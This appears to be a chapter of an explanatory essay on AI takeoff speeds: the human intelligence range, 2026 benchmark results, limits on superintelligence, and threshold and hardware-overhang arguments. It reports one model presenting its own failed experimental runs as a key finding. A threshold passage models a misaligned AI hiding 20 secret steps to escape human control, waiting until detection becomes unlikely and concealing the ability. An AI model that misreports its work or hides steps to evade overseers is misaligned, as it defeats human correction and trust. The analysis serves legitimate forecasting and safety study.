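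These explanations also weaken the argument from similar brains. Human bodies have nearly identical designs, but the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Similar brains could likewise produce very different levels of thought. We therefore can't conclude from similar anatomy that the human range is narrow, or from the wide spread in performance that AI will cross that range slowly.

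Learning where differences in intelligence come from would help more than measuring them again. AI Impacts suggests that if humans became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, we should expect AI systems to gain a lot from being larger. If recent changes to the brain's architecture made humans smarter, better architectures are probably easy to find.

The crossing times are more direct evidence because they concern machines, but they depend on how fast researchers' resources were growing. If computing power doubled every 18 months during the 49 years AI took to cross the human range in chess, it grew about 7 billion times. With faster growth, AI would probably have crossed that range sooner. Past crossing times are therefore poor guides to a period when investment is much larger or AI does part of the research.

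### How the scale changes the answer

Chess also shows that the human range can look wide or narrow depending on the units. Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, convert a difference in points into an expected result. If one player is D points above another, the odds in the stronger player's favour are

10^(D/400) to 1,

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. Equal steps in rating multiply the odds by equal amounts.

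A beginner at chess has an Elo rating of about 800. The human record, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014, is 2882, and the best program in July 2020 had a rating of 3558. In Elo points, the human range covers three-quarters of the distance from the beginner to the program. We could also place players by their odds of beating the beginner, which are about 160,000 to 1 for Carlsen and nearly 8 million to 1 for the program. The human range then covers only 2 per cent of the distance, much as in Yudkowsky's picture.

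The apparent speed of the crossing also depends on the measure. Programs gained an average of about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. If they improved steadily, a graph of their ratings would be a straight line, even near the human record. A gain of 120 points doubles a program's odds of beating a beginner, so those odds would double about every three years. Measured in odds, about half of the crossing would have happened in its last three years.

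The exact figures are uncertain, because nobody tests a beginner against Carlsen 160,000 times and the programs' ratings come from a separate list. But the choice of scale would matter just as much with perfect data. General intelligence has no agreed unit, so "the human range is tiny" has no definite meaning until someone names the scale. For forecasting takeoff, the useful scale would be one on which equal steps take equal effort. In chess, Elo came closer to this than odds did, since ratings rose fairly steadily for decades. Nobody knows whether such a scale exists for general ability.

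### What counts as crossing when ability is uneven?

A chess program has one ability to measure, but a modern language model has thousands, which reach human level in different years. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. The model often works at an expert's level but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

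Even the order of the leading models depends on the field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Models still make simple errors when they have to be right every time, although Mollick's view that the gaps no longer consist of such errors holds for most single attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google with 544 questions that most people find easy. One picture question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The team wrote the questions in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and kept only those that at least one of a panel of models had answered wrongly. Each of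 18 models then answered every question six times.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. A stricter measure was the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires sixteen correct answers. On that measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 per cent.

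Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fall at random, it will give sixteen correct answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, and the rest came from questions it answered correctly on only some attempts.

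More surprisingly, the five best models were more accurate on a single try than people were, even on questions chosen because earlier models had failed them. Four people attempted each original question with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and the team kept the questions that at least three of them solved. Individuals answered those correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent people are. Someone who made random errors at that rate would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about a fifth of the time, although real people probably repeat their correct answers more reliably than that. The results show that the models are less reliable than their headline scores suggest, but not that they are less reliable than people.

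People and models also fail at different things. Across 19 types of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, and errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of their wrong answers. Models therefore can't be placed at a single point on the human range, because a model can outperform the strongest human at deduction and do little better than the weakest at counting keys on a ring.

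Longer tasks combine many such abilities, and models are further from the human standard on them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Even within one task, then, when a model reaches "human level" depends on whether it is compared with a contractor or with Epoch's own staff.

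An earlier round of the test, in October 2026, used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against a list of requirements for each task, where 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task to AI. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the systems it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the systems' abilities.

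The figure is lower for paid freelance work. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI's work on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis with a paid professional's. When the index first appeared, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, an older model than those in Epoch's tests.

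None of these percentages measures how much of the human range AI has crossed. Google's team selected questions that models had got wrong, and Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Tests designed this way focus on tasks that are still hard for AI and leave out much of what it can already do.

If crossing the human range means passing the best people at every task, AI began crossing it decades ago with games such as draughts and has still not finished. But it may cross the range for a particular task in months. People would then have plenty of warning that AI was improving in general, but those who do a particular job might have very little. At 65 per cent of Epoch's standard, a person still has to check the work and repair each mistake, and Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over a task only when AI meets the full standard.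 AI could therefore improve at a job for years without replacing the people who do it, then replace them after a small final gain.

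## How far above humans could intelligence go, and what would it buy?

A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligent machine could do no better. Chess programs play far better than any person, but this has had little effect outside the game. How far machines could surpass the best humans at a task is therefore a separate question from how much the extra ability would achieve. On some tasks, even a small improvement over the best humans may be very valuable.

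### What could set a ceiling

Some tasks limit how much intelligence can help, because more intelligence cannot improve on the best possible conclusion from the available information. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, reaches this limit in every environment, but no computer can run it, so the practical limit must be lower. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly and may be close to perfect in parts of harder games. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era post on the blog Second Thoughts, notes that chess computers given vast amounts of time to analyse openings mostly choose the ones people had already used for decades.

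Intelligence also has physical limits, because computing takes energy and signals take time to travel. These limits seem far away. A human body uses about 100 watts, according to *But won't we run out of data*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A 100-megawatt data centre uses a million times as much. Developers could run short of electricity or money long before they reached any physical limit, but the brain shows that human-level thought can run on very little power.

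The type of hardware might matter too. Any computer can imitate any other if it has unlimited memory and time, but no real computer has either. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) concludes that human-like thinking may run well only on something very like living brain tissue. That would make it hard to copy the brain, but it would not limit machines that solve the same problems in other ways. Kelly expects the main benefit of AI to come from its thinking differently from people.

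A family of algorithms can reach its limit while better ones remain undiscovered. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that AI techniques may still reach a limit before superintelligence. That limit could be near human level, but it would last only until someone found a better method.

The best reason to expect AI to level off near the ability of the best humans is that it learns from human data. As Byrnes argued, a system that mostly imitates people may get no further than what they already know. This limit disappears where a machine can get feedback from another source, as AlphaGo Zero did from its own games.

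### Why the brain is unlikely to be the limit

Several constraints on the brain are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, notes that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, that the brain uses a lot of energy, and that neurons send signals slowly and somewhat unreliably. Sotala sees no obvious reason why the gains from extra intelligence should run out at exactly the level these constraints allow.

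Fast nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two million times as fast. A machine will not think two million times as fast as a human, because it may need many operations to do the work of one neuron. But even a tenfold advantage would let it do a year's human thinking in about five weeks.

Size is a weaker argument for intelligence far above ours. A machine can fill a building, but wiring takes up a growing share of a brain as it gets larger, and big computers spend time moving data between chips. Elephants have about 267 billion neurons to our 86 billion, according to Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, although they need many of them to control their huge bodies. The human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, which suggests that a brain's organisation matters as well as its size.

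People also cannot copy a skill from one person to another. Gwern notes that producing a Go world champion takes a search through millions of children and at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone with the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. Copies increase what machines can do together, even if none is smarter than a person. But the benefit has limits. Second Thoughts imagines a million Einsteins working on one project and expects them to spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

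Within the human range, at least, greater intelligence seems to keep bringing benefits, even among the most able people. Sotala cites a 50-year study that compared young people within the top 1 per cent of ability. Of the top quarter of this group, 7.5 per cent later earned patents, against 3.8 per cent of the bottom quarter and 1 per cent of the general population. Ambition and better schools may explain part of the difference.

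### Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions

Kevin Kelly doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything, because in Kelly's view intelligence consists of many separate abilities, each with its own scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is bad at most other things. Kelly also argues that designers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose machine will do each task worse than a specialised one. Finally, Kelly asks "Why can't we be at the maximum?", since every known physical quantity is finite and intelligence probably is too.

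Yudkowsky and Soares, replying in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they argue that animal intelligence has many dimensions too, and humans are still far more capable than chimpanzees. A machine could similarly outclass people despite having its own limitations.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that humans are at the maximum. Even if a limit must exist, we can't infer from that where it is. Trade-offs are also less restrictive than they seem, because they apply to a fixed amount of resources. A new car can be both faster and cheaper than an older one, even though no car can be both the fastest and the cheapest on the market. A general AI can also use specialised programs. Kelly is right, though, that machines may far surpass people in some abilities and not in others,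 so we have to consider separately how far each ability could rise above the human level.

### Mathematics as evidence of headroom

The evidence from mathematics is now strong. In mid-2025, AI matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) shows that by the end of 2026 it was superhuman at solving open problems. The paper ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many were resolved in each period. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

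djbinder found no support for the idea that AI's high count of results comes from counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, which a computer can look for by trial and error. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The proof checker Lean fully certified the results for 42 per cent. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6 per cent of them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

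It is harder to tell how far above the best mathematicians this puts AI. Resolving 32 problems in half a year is more than 60 times the earlier rate, but the rate depends on effort as well as ability, and AI can work on thousands of problems at once. And how often papers mention a problem is only a rough guide to its difficulty.

One reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) hints at where the advantage comes from. The mathematician Roman Sauer had a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it in solutions to two unrelated problems, and Sauer called both solutions "deeply creative". A mathematician has a few such tricks and applies them repeatedly. A model that has read most of the literature can try everybody's tricks on every problem, which may account for much of its lead even if its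 individual steps are no deeper than a person's.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. Computers can check proofs, which makes it easy to train models on mathematics and to discard their failures. OpenAI's model made no progress on more than 90 per cent of the problems it tried, and this did no harm. A company that tested 4,000 drugs on patients to find 372 that worked would injure many people. Errors in mathematics are also found quickly. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. In business or foreign policy, mistakes can take years to notice, and people may never agree that they were mistakes.

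The new theorems have had little practical effect so far. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the two limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million. The proof was a huge advance for number theory, but Leech and colleagues put its practical value at "none", since it only removes the element of chance from some methods that already work quickly. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he expects some to prove useful once mathematicians understand the ideas behind them.

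### When harder problems outrun faster machines

The writer Ramez Naam argues that extra intelligence will achieve less and less, because important problems get harder faster than machines get better. He draws on computational complexity theory, which describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

Suppose a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices, only one combination is right, and the only way to find it is to try combinations one by one. There are 2^n combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A machine 1,000 times as fast can handle only about 10 more choices in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. If the slower machine can search all the combinations of 50 choices in a day, the faster one can search those of about 60.

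Whether those 10 choices matter depends on the problem. With 55 choices, the slow machine needs 32 days and the fast one 46 minutes, which could easily decide a race between them. With 100 choices, the slow machine needs about 3 trillion years and the fast one 3 billion, so neither will ever finish. Understanding the problem can help much more than speed. If an insight cuts the plausible options per choice from 2 to an average of 1.2, even the slow machine can handle 190 choices in a day. But some problems have no such shortcut. Cipher designers, for example, try to ensure that a wrong key gives no clue to the right one.

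Naam applies this reasoning to AI that designs AI. He argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.41, or 70 per cent of 2. Gwern objects that the AI could do better by copying itself.

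Naam's calculation also contradicts its own starting point, in which a human team at level 1 builds an AI at level 2. By the same rule, that team could have designed only a level 1 machine. If we keep the starting point and scale the square rule to fit it, the AI's first successor would be at about level 2.8, and later ones would approach 4. Diminishing returns would eventually stop this growth, but well above the human level.

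### Gwern's reply

Gwern disputes all three claims needed to conclude that complexity makes AI weak: that most important tasks are hard in this technical sense, that better agents can solve only slightly larger versions of them, and that those slightly better solutions bring small rewards that never add up.

Complexity results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. A salesman choosing the shortest route through 20 cities has about 60 million billion options. Yet programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the best possible. Naam's example of a hard problem was protein folding, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately without simulating every atom.

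An agent can often change a problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, the fixed differences in speed between one machine or program and another. Better code and specialised chips can make one agent thousands of times as fast as another, even when the problem's difficulty grows just as steeply for both. A powerful agent can also obtain more computers.

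Nobody has proved that the hard problems lack a general shortcut. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which asks if every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, still described it as open at the end of November. A week earlier, Anthropic had released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for it.

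Small advantages can also compound. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. Their Elo ratings imply that, ignoring draws, Komodo would win about 94 per cent of games and 99.8 per cent of best-of-five matches. Small differences in reliability also compound in a long project if any mistake makes the whole project fail. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step project only 37 per cent of the time, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete it 90 per cent of the time. Second Thoughts adds that if a weaker programmer's plan has twice as many steps and each takes twice as long, the whole project takes four times as long.

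Gwern's reply refutes the claim that complexity theory by itself makes AI weak, but it does not show that more intelligence always brings large rewards. Many of its examples are contests, where someone who is slightly better can take the whole prize. A slightly better trader may make a fortune, but being slightly better than other researchers will not cure a disease if the cure requires far more ability than anyone has.

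### Sotala on expertise and the limits of prediction

Uncertainty can limit the value of intelligence even when computing power is plentiful. Sotala quotes Neil Lawrence, who argues that errors build up as we predict further ahead, until the predictions become useless. The arithmetic is similar to that of the search. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

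Sotala accepts that such limits exist but asks how close people are to them. Research on expertise suggests that experts rely on "mental representations", patterns they use to judge what matters in a situation and what is likely to happen next. A firefighter can picture how a rescue harness would pull on someone's body before attaching it. People learn these patterns through practice with clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get such feedback and become highly skilled, but research has found that parole officers and stockbrokers, who get much less, perform badly.

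Political forecasting has limits, but most people fall well short of them. Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted long-term political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. In a later project on shorter-term questions, some participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better than the rest. In the first year they scored 0.25 and the others 0.37, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better. The superforecasters' forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead.

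A machine might forecast better than the superforecasters. Sotala cites research showing that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is small. An AI could consider many more causes and follow several lines of research at once. It could also learn from data that people cannot use well. For example, programs have used Facebook "likes" to judge people's personalities slightly more accurately than those people's friends did.

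Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction would not constrain AI much, and that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible. An AI would not need a complete plan in advance, just as a chess player can win by responding better to each new position. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. It shows that most people predict much less well than is possible, but not that a machine could quickly gain the knowledge it would need to take over. Sotala thinks an AI could learn a lot about human behaviour from existing records, though it would probably need new experiments in fields such as physics.

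### How much does intelligence speed up a search?

The simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* puts numbers on the value of choosing experiments well. A simulated researcher has a list of hypotheses, and a fraction r of them would lead to progress. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, the researcher picks the best hypothesis. Otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore

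β + (1 − β) × r.

An ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If half of the hypotheses are productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 55 and 95 per cent, so the superintelligent researcher is 1.7 times as fast. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, their chances are 10.9 and 90.1 per cent, and the superintelligent researcher is 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage cannot exceed ninefold (0.9 divided by 0.1), however rare productive hypotheses are.

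Hendrik Luuk, who designed the simulation, ran it 100 times for each of six scenarios. The 1.8-fold speed-up mentioned earlier came from the easiest one, where the researchers began with 70 per cent of the relevant knowledge. When Luuk added three useless hypotheses for every real one, the superintelligent researcher's advantage over the ordinary one rose to 7.5-fold. The advantage grew because the ordinary researcher wasted far more time on useless tests, while the superintelligent one needed 13 steps instead of 12.

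The largest advantage over the ordinary researcher was 8.9-fold, in a physical scenario where each test took 100 times as long as in the digital ones. Even a researcher that always made the best available choice needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital scenario.

The ninefold limit depends on an assumption about how far above humans intelligence could go. Luuk set the ordinary researcher at 0.1 on a scale that ends at 1, so no machine could be more than ten times as good. With a β of 0.009 for the weaker researcher, the superintelligent one had a 55-fold advantage. The simulated researchers also choose hypotheses only from a fixed list and test them one at a time. A real superintelligence might think of an unlisted hypothesis, invent a cheaper test or run many tests at once.

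The time tests take is harder to avoid. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take days or years to react in an experiment, and physicists 1,000 times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn what happens in a collision. Computer simulations can narrow the options, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out.

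Sometimes, though, people already have the evidence and fail to see what it means. Second Thoughts gives the example of Darwin, whose theory explained living things that people had been looking at for thousands of years. Einstein developed general relativity before any observation required it, and without him, physicists might have taken much longer to find it. If researchers often miss such discoveries, a superintelligent AI could make rapid progress with existing data, but if they rarely do, it would spend most of its time waiting for new results. For AI research, Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be about three times or a thousand times as productive as people.

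## When would crossing a threshold cause a sudden takeoff?

A threshold takeoff, in which AI quickly becomes far more capable, is most plausible if intelligence is simple and its range is wide. But even if intelligence is simple, AI can improve in stages, as language models have. A sudden takeoff therefore also needs some mechanism by which a small change to a system makes it much more capable.

### How a small change can have a large effect

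The missing ability might be quite ordinary. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may hold AI back in a way that never affected humans. Suppose an AI spends seven hours of every eight-hour day rereading its notes to recover what it knew the day before, leaving one hour for new work. If developers fixed its memory, it would have all eight hours, and its output would rise eightfold without any improvement in its reasoning. But if its memory improved in stages, its output would rise in stages too, so a missing ability would cause a sudden jump only if the AI gained it more or less all at once.

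Long tasks can produce a jump even when nothing is missing. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes happen independently. An AI that gets each step right with probability p will finish the task with probability p^20.

| Reliability at each step | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If an AI's error rate fell steadily from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, someone who counted only finished tasks would see it go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

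One new skill could have the same effect. If an AI with 90 per cent reliability per step learns to notice its mistakes and retry each failed step once, both attempts fail only 1 per cent of the time. Its chance of finishing the task rises from 12 to 82 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a second attempt often repeats the first one's mistake.

A critical level works differently. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next round, so n rounds multiply the number of neutrons by k^n. If k is 0.999, only about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 rounds. If k is 1.001, each original neutron has become about 22,000. Yudkowsky uses these two values to show that a tiny change in a mechanism can reverse its result. An hour before the first reactor reached the critical level, it was close to that level but producing much less power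 than it would after reaching it.

The comparison with a nuclear reactor holds only where there is a similar feedback loop, such as knowledge helping people gain more knowledge or AI helping to build better AI. Physicists could measure how close their reactor was to the critical level, but Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody can do this for AI, because nobody knows which change made humans generally intelligent.

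### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold in intelligence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains have the same main structures, but the human brain is three or four times as large. Evolution enlarged it in small steps and added no special part for engineering. Natural selection shaped the human brain for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, yet it can also do nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change to a chimpanzee-like mind can open up a huge number of new fields at once.

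The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and a chimpanzee with slightly better abstract reasoning would have gained little from it in the forest. Human usefulness could therefore rise abruptly as a side effect of changes that were gradual by evolution's standard. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so they should exploit every small gain as soon as it becomes available. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, this implies that it should be possible to build agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that resemble humans but are somewhat less capable.

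In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) later passage-by-passage reply to the essay, Yudkowsky objects that Christiano has only shown that AI might develop differently from human intelligence. He argues that whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small change that produced very general ability, so such changes must exist for AI researchers to find too. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* grants that such changes probably existed but asks whether human developers would overlook them. Developers who keep trying simple, powerful changes should find most of them early, while their systems are still weak.

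Yudkowsky thinks it is quite plausible that generality will first appear in a system simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But unlike early humans, that system might already write code and do exact arithmetic. Its developers could also soon give it 100 times as much computing power, whereas early humans had to wait for evolution to enlarge their brains.

Language models provide a partial test of whether greater size alone can carry a system over a threshold. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That growth amounts to more than five successive fourfold increases, each at least as large as the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's. The models improved enormously, but no single increase took them from chimpanzee-like to human-like achievements. Greater size alone is evidently not enough for every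 kind of system, though it might be for one with a different design.

AI Impacts also doubts that individual brains explain human success. Language lets people share and keep discoveries. Suppose each discovery led on average to 0.9 further discoveries before people forgot it. A chain starting from one discovery would end after about ten. If the average rose to 1.1, the chain could grow indefinitely. A slight improvement in speech or memory might have raised our ancestors' average above one. AI has had access to human language and science from the beginning, so it may never have to cross the same threshold.

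The comparison with chimpanzees therefore shows that a jump is possible, but gives little indication of how likely one is for AI. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which aims to criticise Christiano's answer, calls the arguments speculative and reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who argues from how the brain works that intelligence has a simple core, has given one of the most detailed recent accounts of a threshold takeoff. He expects a brain-like AI that would have to work things out for itself, much as AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, rather than imitate human text as language models do. He thinks AI researchers would barely notice it until it was almost finished.

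Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, while the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions. He puts the calendar time at two years at most, and possibly zero if a single training run of a couple of weeks carried the system past both points. He again compares this to AlphaZero, where reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and going far beyond it took very little more.

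Ordinary human effort would be enough to cause this takeoff, without AI improving AI, because recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to make more intelligent, would be so low. Byrnes thinks that an AI capable of excellent AI research would already be excellent at everything else, so the critical part of the takeoff would be over before the AI could speed up its own development.

Byrnes also challenges those who predict slow progress to name the bottleneck. It would have to let the new AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence for years, despite hundreds of person-years of work. A shortage of speed, copies or size wouldn't qualify, because developers could quickly add more. Byrnes can't think of anything that would.

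That is weak evidence about a technology nobody has built. Language models have had this kind of bottleneck, because they did impressive work for years while remaining unreliable on long projects. A brain-like AI might also learn poorly at first. If it had to learn from the physical world, slow experiments could hold it back no matter how good its algorithm was.

The scenario also requires language models to fall short of superintelligence. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that they would never reach it and would remain research tools, much like programming software. Their success in mathematics already casts doubt on that. If they keep improving, they may help discover his new method, which would then arrive in a world that already had very capable AI. Byrnes considers this possibility and says he would still worry most about what happened after the discovery.

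### Why a weaker version normally comes first

Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to precede any extremely intelligent one, and he thinks it would already transform the world. His reason is partly financial. If a company could raise enough money to build an AI capable of taking over the world, another company could probably have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that merely transformed the economy, and collected enormous profits in the meantime. Investors looking for such opportunities would fund systems of intermediate ability.

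Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At a growth rate of 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI would therefore transform the world before the most powerful systems arrived. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

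AI Impacts supports the gradual view with evidence from the history of technology. It measures the size of a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Chess programs, for example, made a jump of just over five years in 2007. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years in any technology, including those in nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. Its search was incomplete, but jumps of that size seem to be rare.

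Even a sharp threshold in usefulness need not cause a jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times as useful once their bullets travel at 500 metres a second. If current guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, manufacturers will accept almost a hundredfold increase in cost to reach the threshold early. The first gun to cross it is far better than earlier guns but also far more expensive, and it becomes affordable only gradually. Similarly, if developers knew that a certain level of AI would be extremely valuable, they would pay for a slow and costly version first.

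Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system has predecessors, but argues that one with 95 per cent of the ideas can have far less than 95 per cent of the effect. For example, no earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Economic growth might also give no warning of a takeoff, because regulation and slow adoption hold back weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely speeds up its release if trials and approval take up most of the time. Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at its usual rate until an AI is powerful enough to act without anyone's permission.

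An AI's incentives can also create a threshold. Suppose a misaligned AI would need 20 secret steps to escape human control, and its operators had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each one. They would catch it 64 per cent of the time, so it would have good reason to behave well and wait. If the chance of detection fell to 0.1 per cent a step, they would catch it only 2 per cent of the time. A gradual improvement in its ability to hide could therefore cause a sudden change in its behaviour.

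Christiano's argument is most convincing for abilities that companies can sell, because developers compete to provide those as early as possible. The record of language models fits his view well, since weak general systems appeared years ago and have improved while earning money. That record can't refute Yudkowsky, who allows for smooth progress right up to a threshold, but it does favour Christiano, who predicted smooth progress. Christiano's argument is much weaker for an ability such as escaping control, because no company sells it and an AI that had most of it might have reason not to show it.

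### Hardware overhang

How sharp a takeoff is also depends on how much computing power is available when the right software appears. Computing power beyond what one human-level system needs is called a hardware overhang. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) summarises an argument he made with Carl Shulman. If the software is ready early, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, and they can add copies only as hardware improves. If the software arrives late, hardware will have improved enough for developers to run many copies at once, or a larger and faster version.

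Suppose that when computers first become powerful enough, running one human-level AI costs $1 billion a year, and that the cost of computing halves every two years. If the software is ready by then, a budget of $1 billion a year pays for one copy at first, two copies after two years and 32 after ten. If the software arrives ten years later, the cost has halved five times, to about $31 million, and the same budget pays for 32 copies immediately. Both cases reach 32 copies in the same year, but only in the first have people had ten years to study the system and adapt to it.

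The overhang would be much larger in Byrnes's scenario. He expects that if one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of such AIs.

Shulman and Sandberg thought software was probably holding AI back. Since 1970, computing power had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. They suspected that progress depended on rare insights that have to come one after another, so 1,000 researchers working for ten years would probably achieve more than 10,000 working for one.

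AI Impacts doubts that easy copying alone can create a jump. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers, but most of those computers already have a slightly worse one. Similarly, 32 copies of a new AI change little if 32 copies of an AI nearly as good are already running. Copying makes a jump larger only if the new system is already much better than what it replaces.

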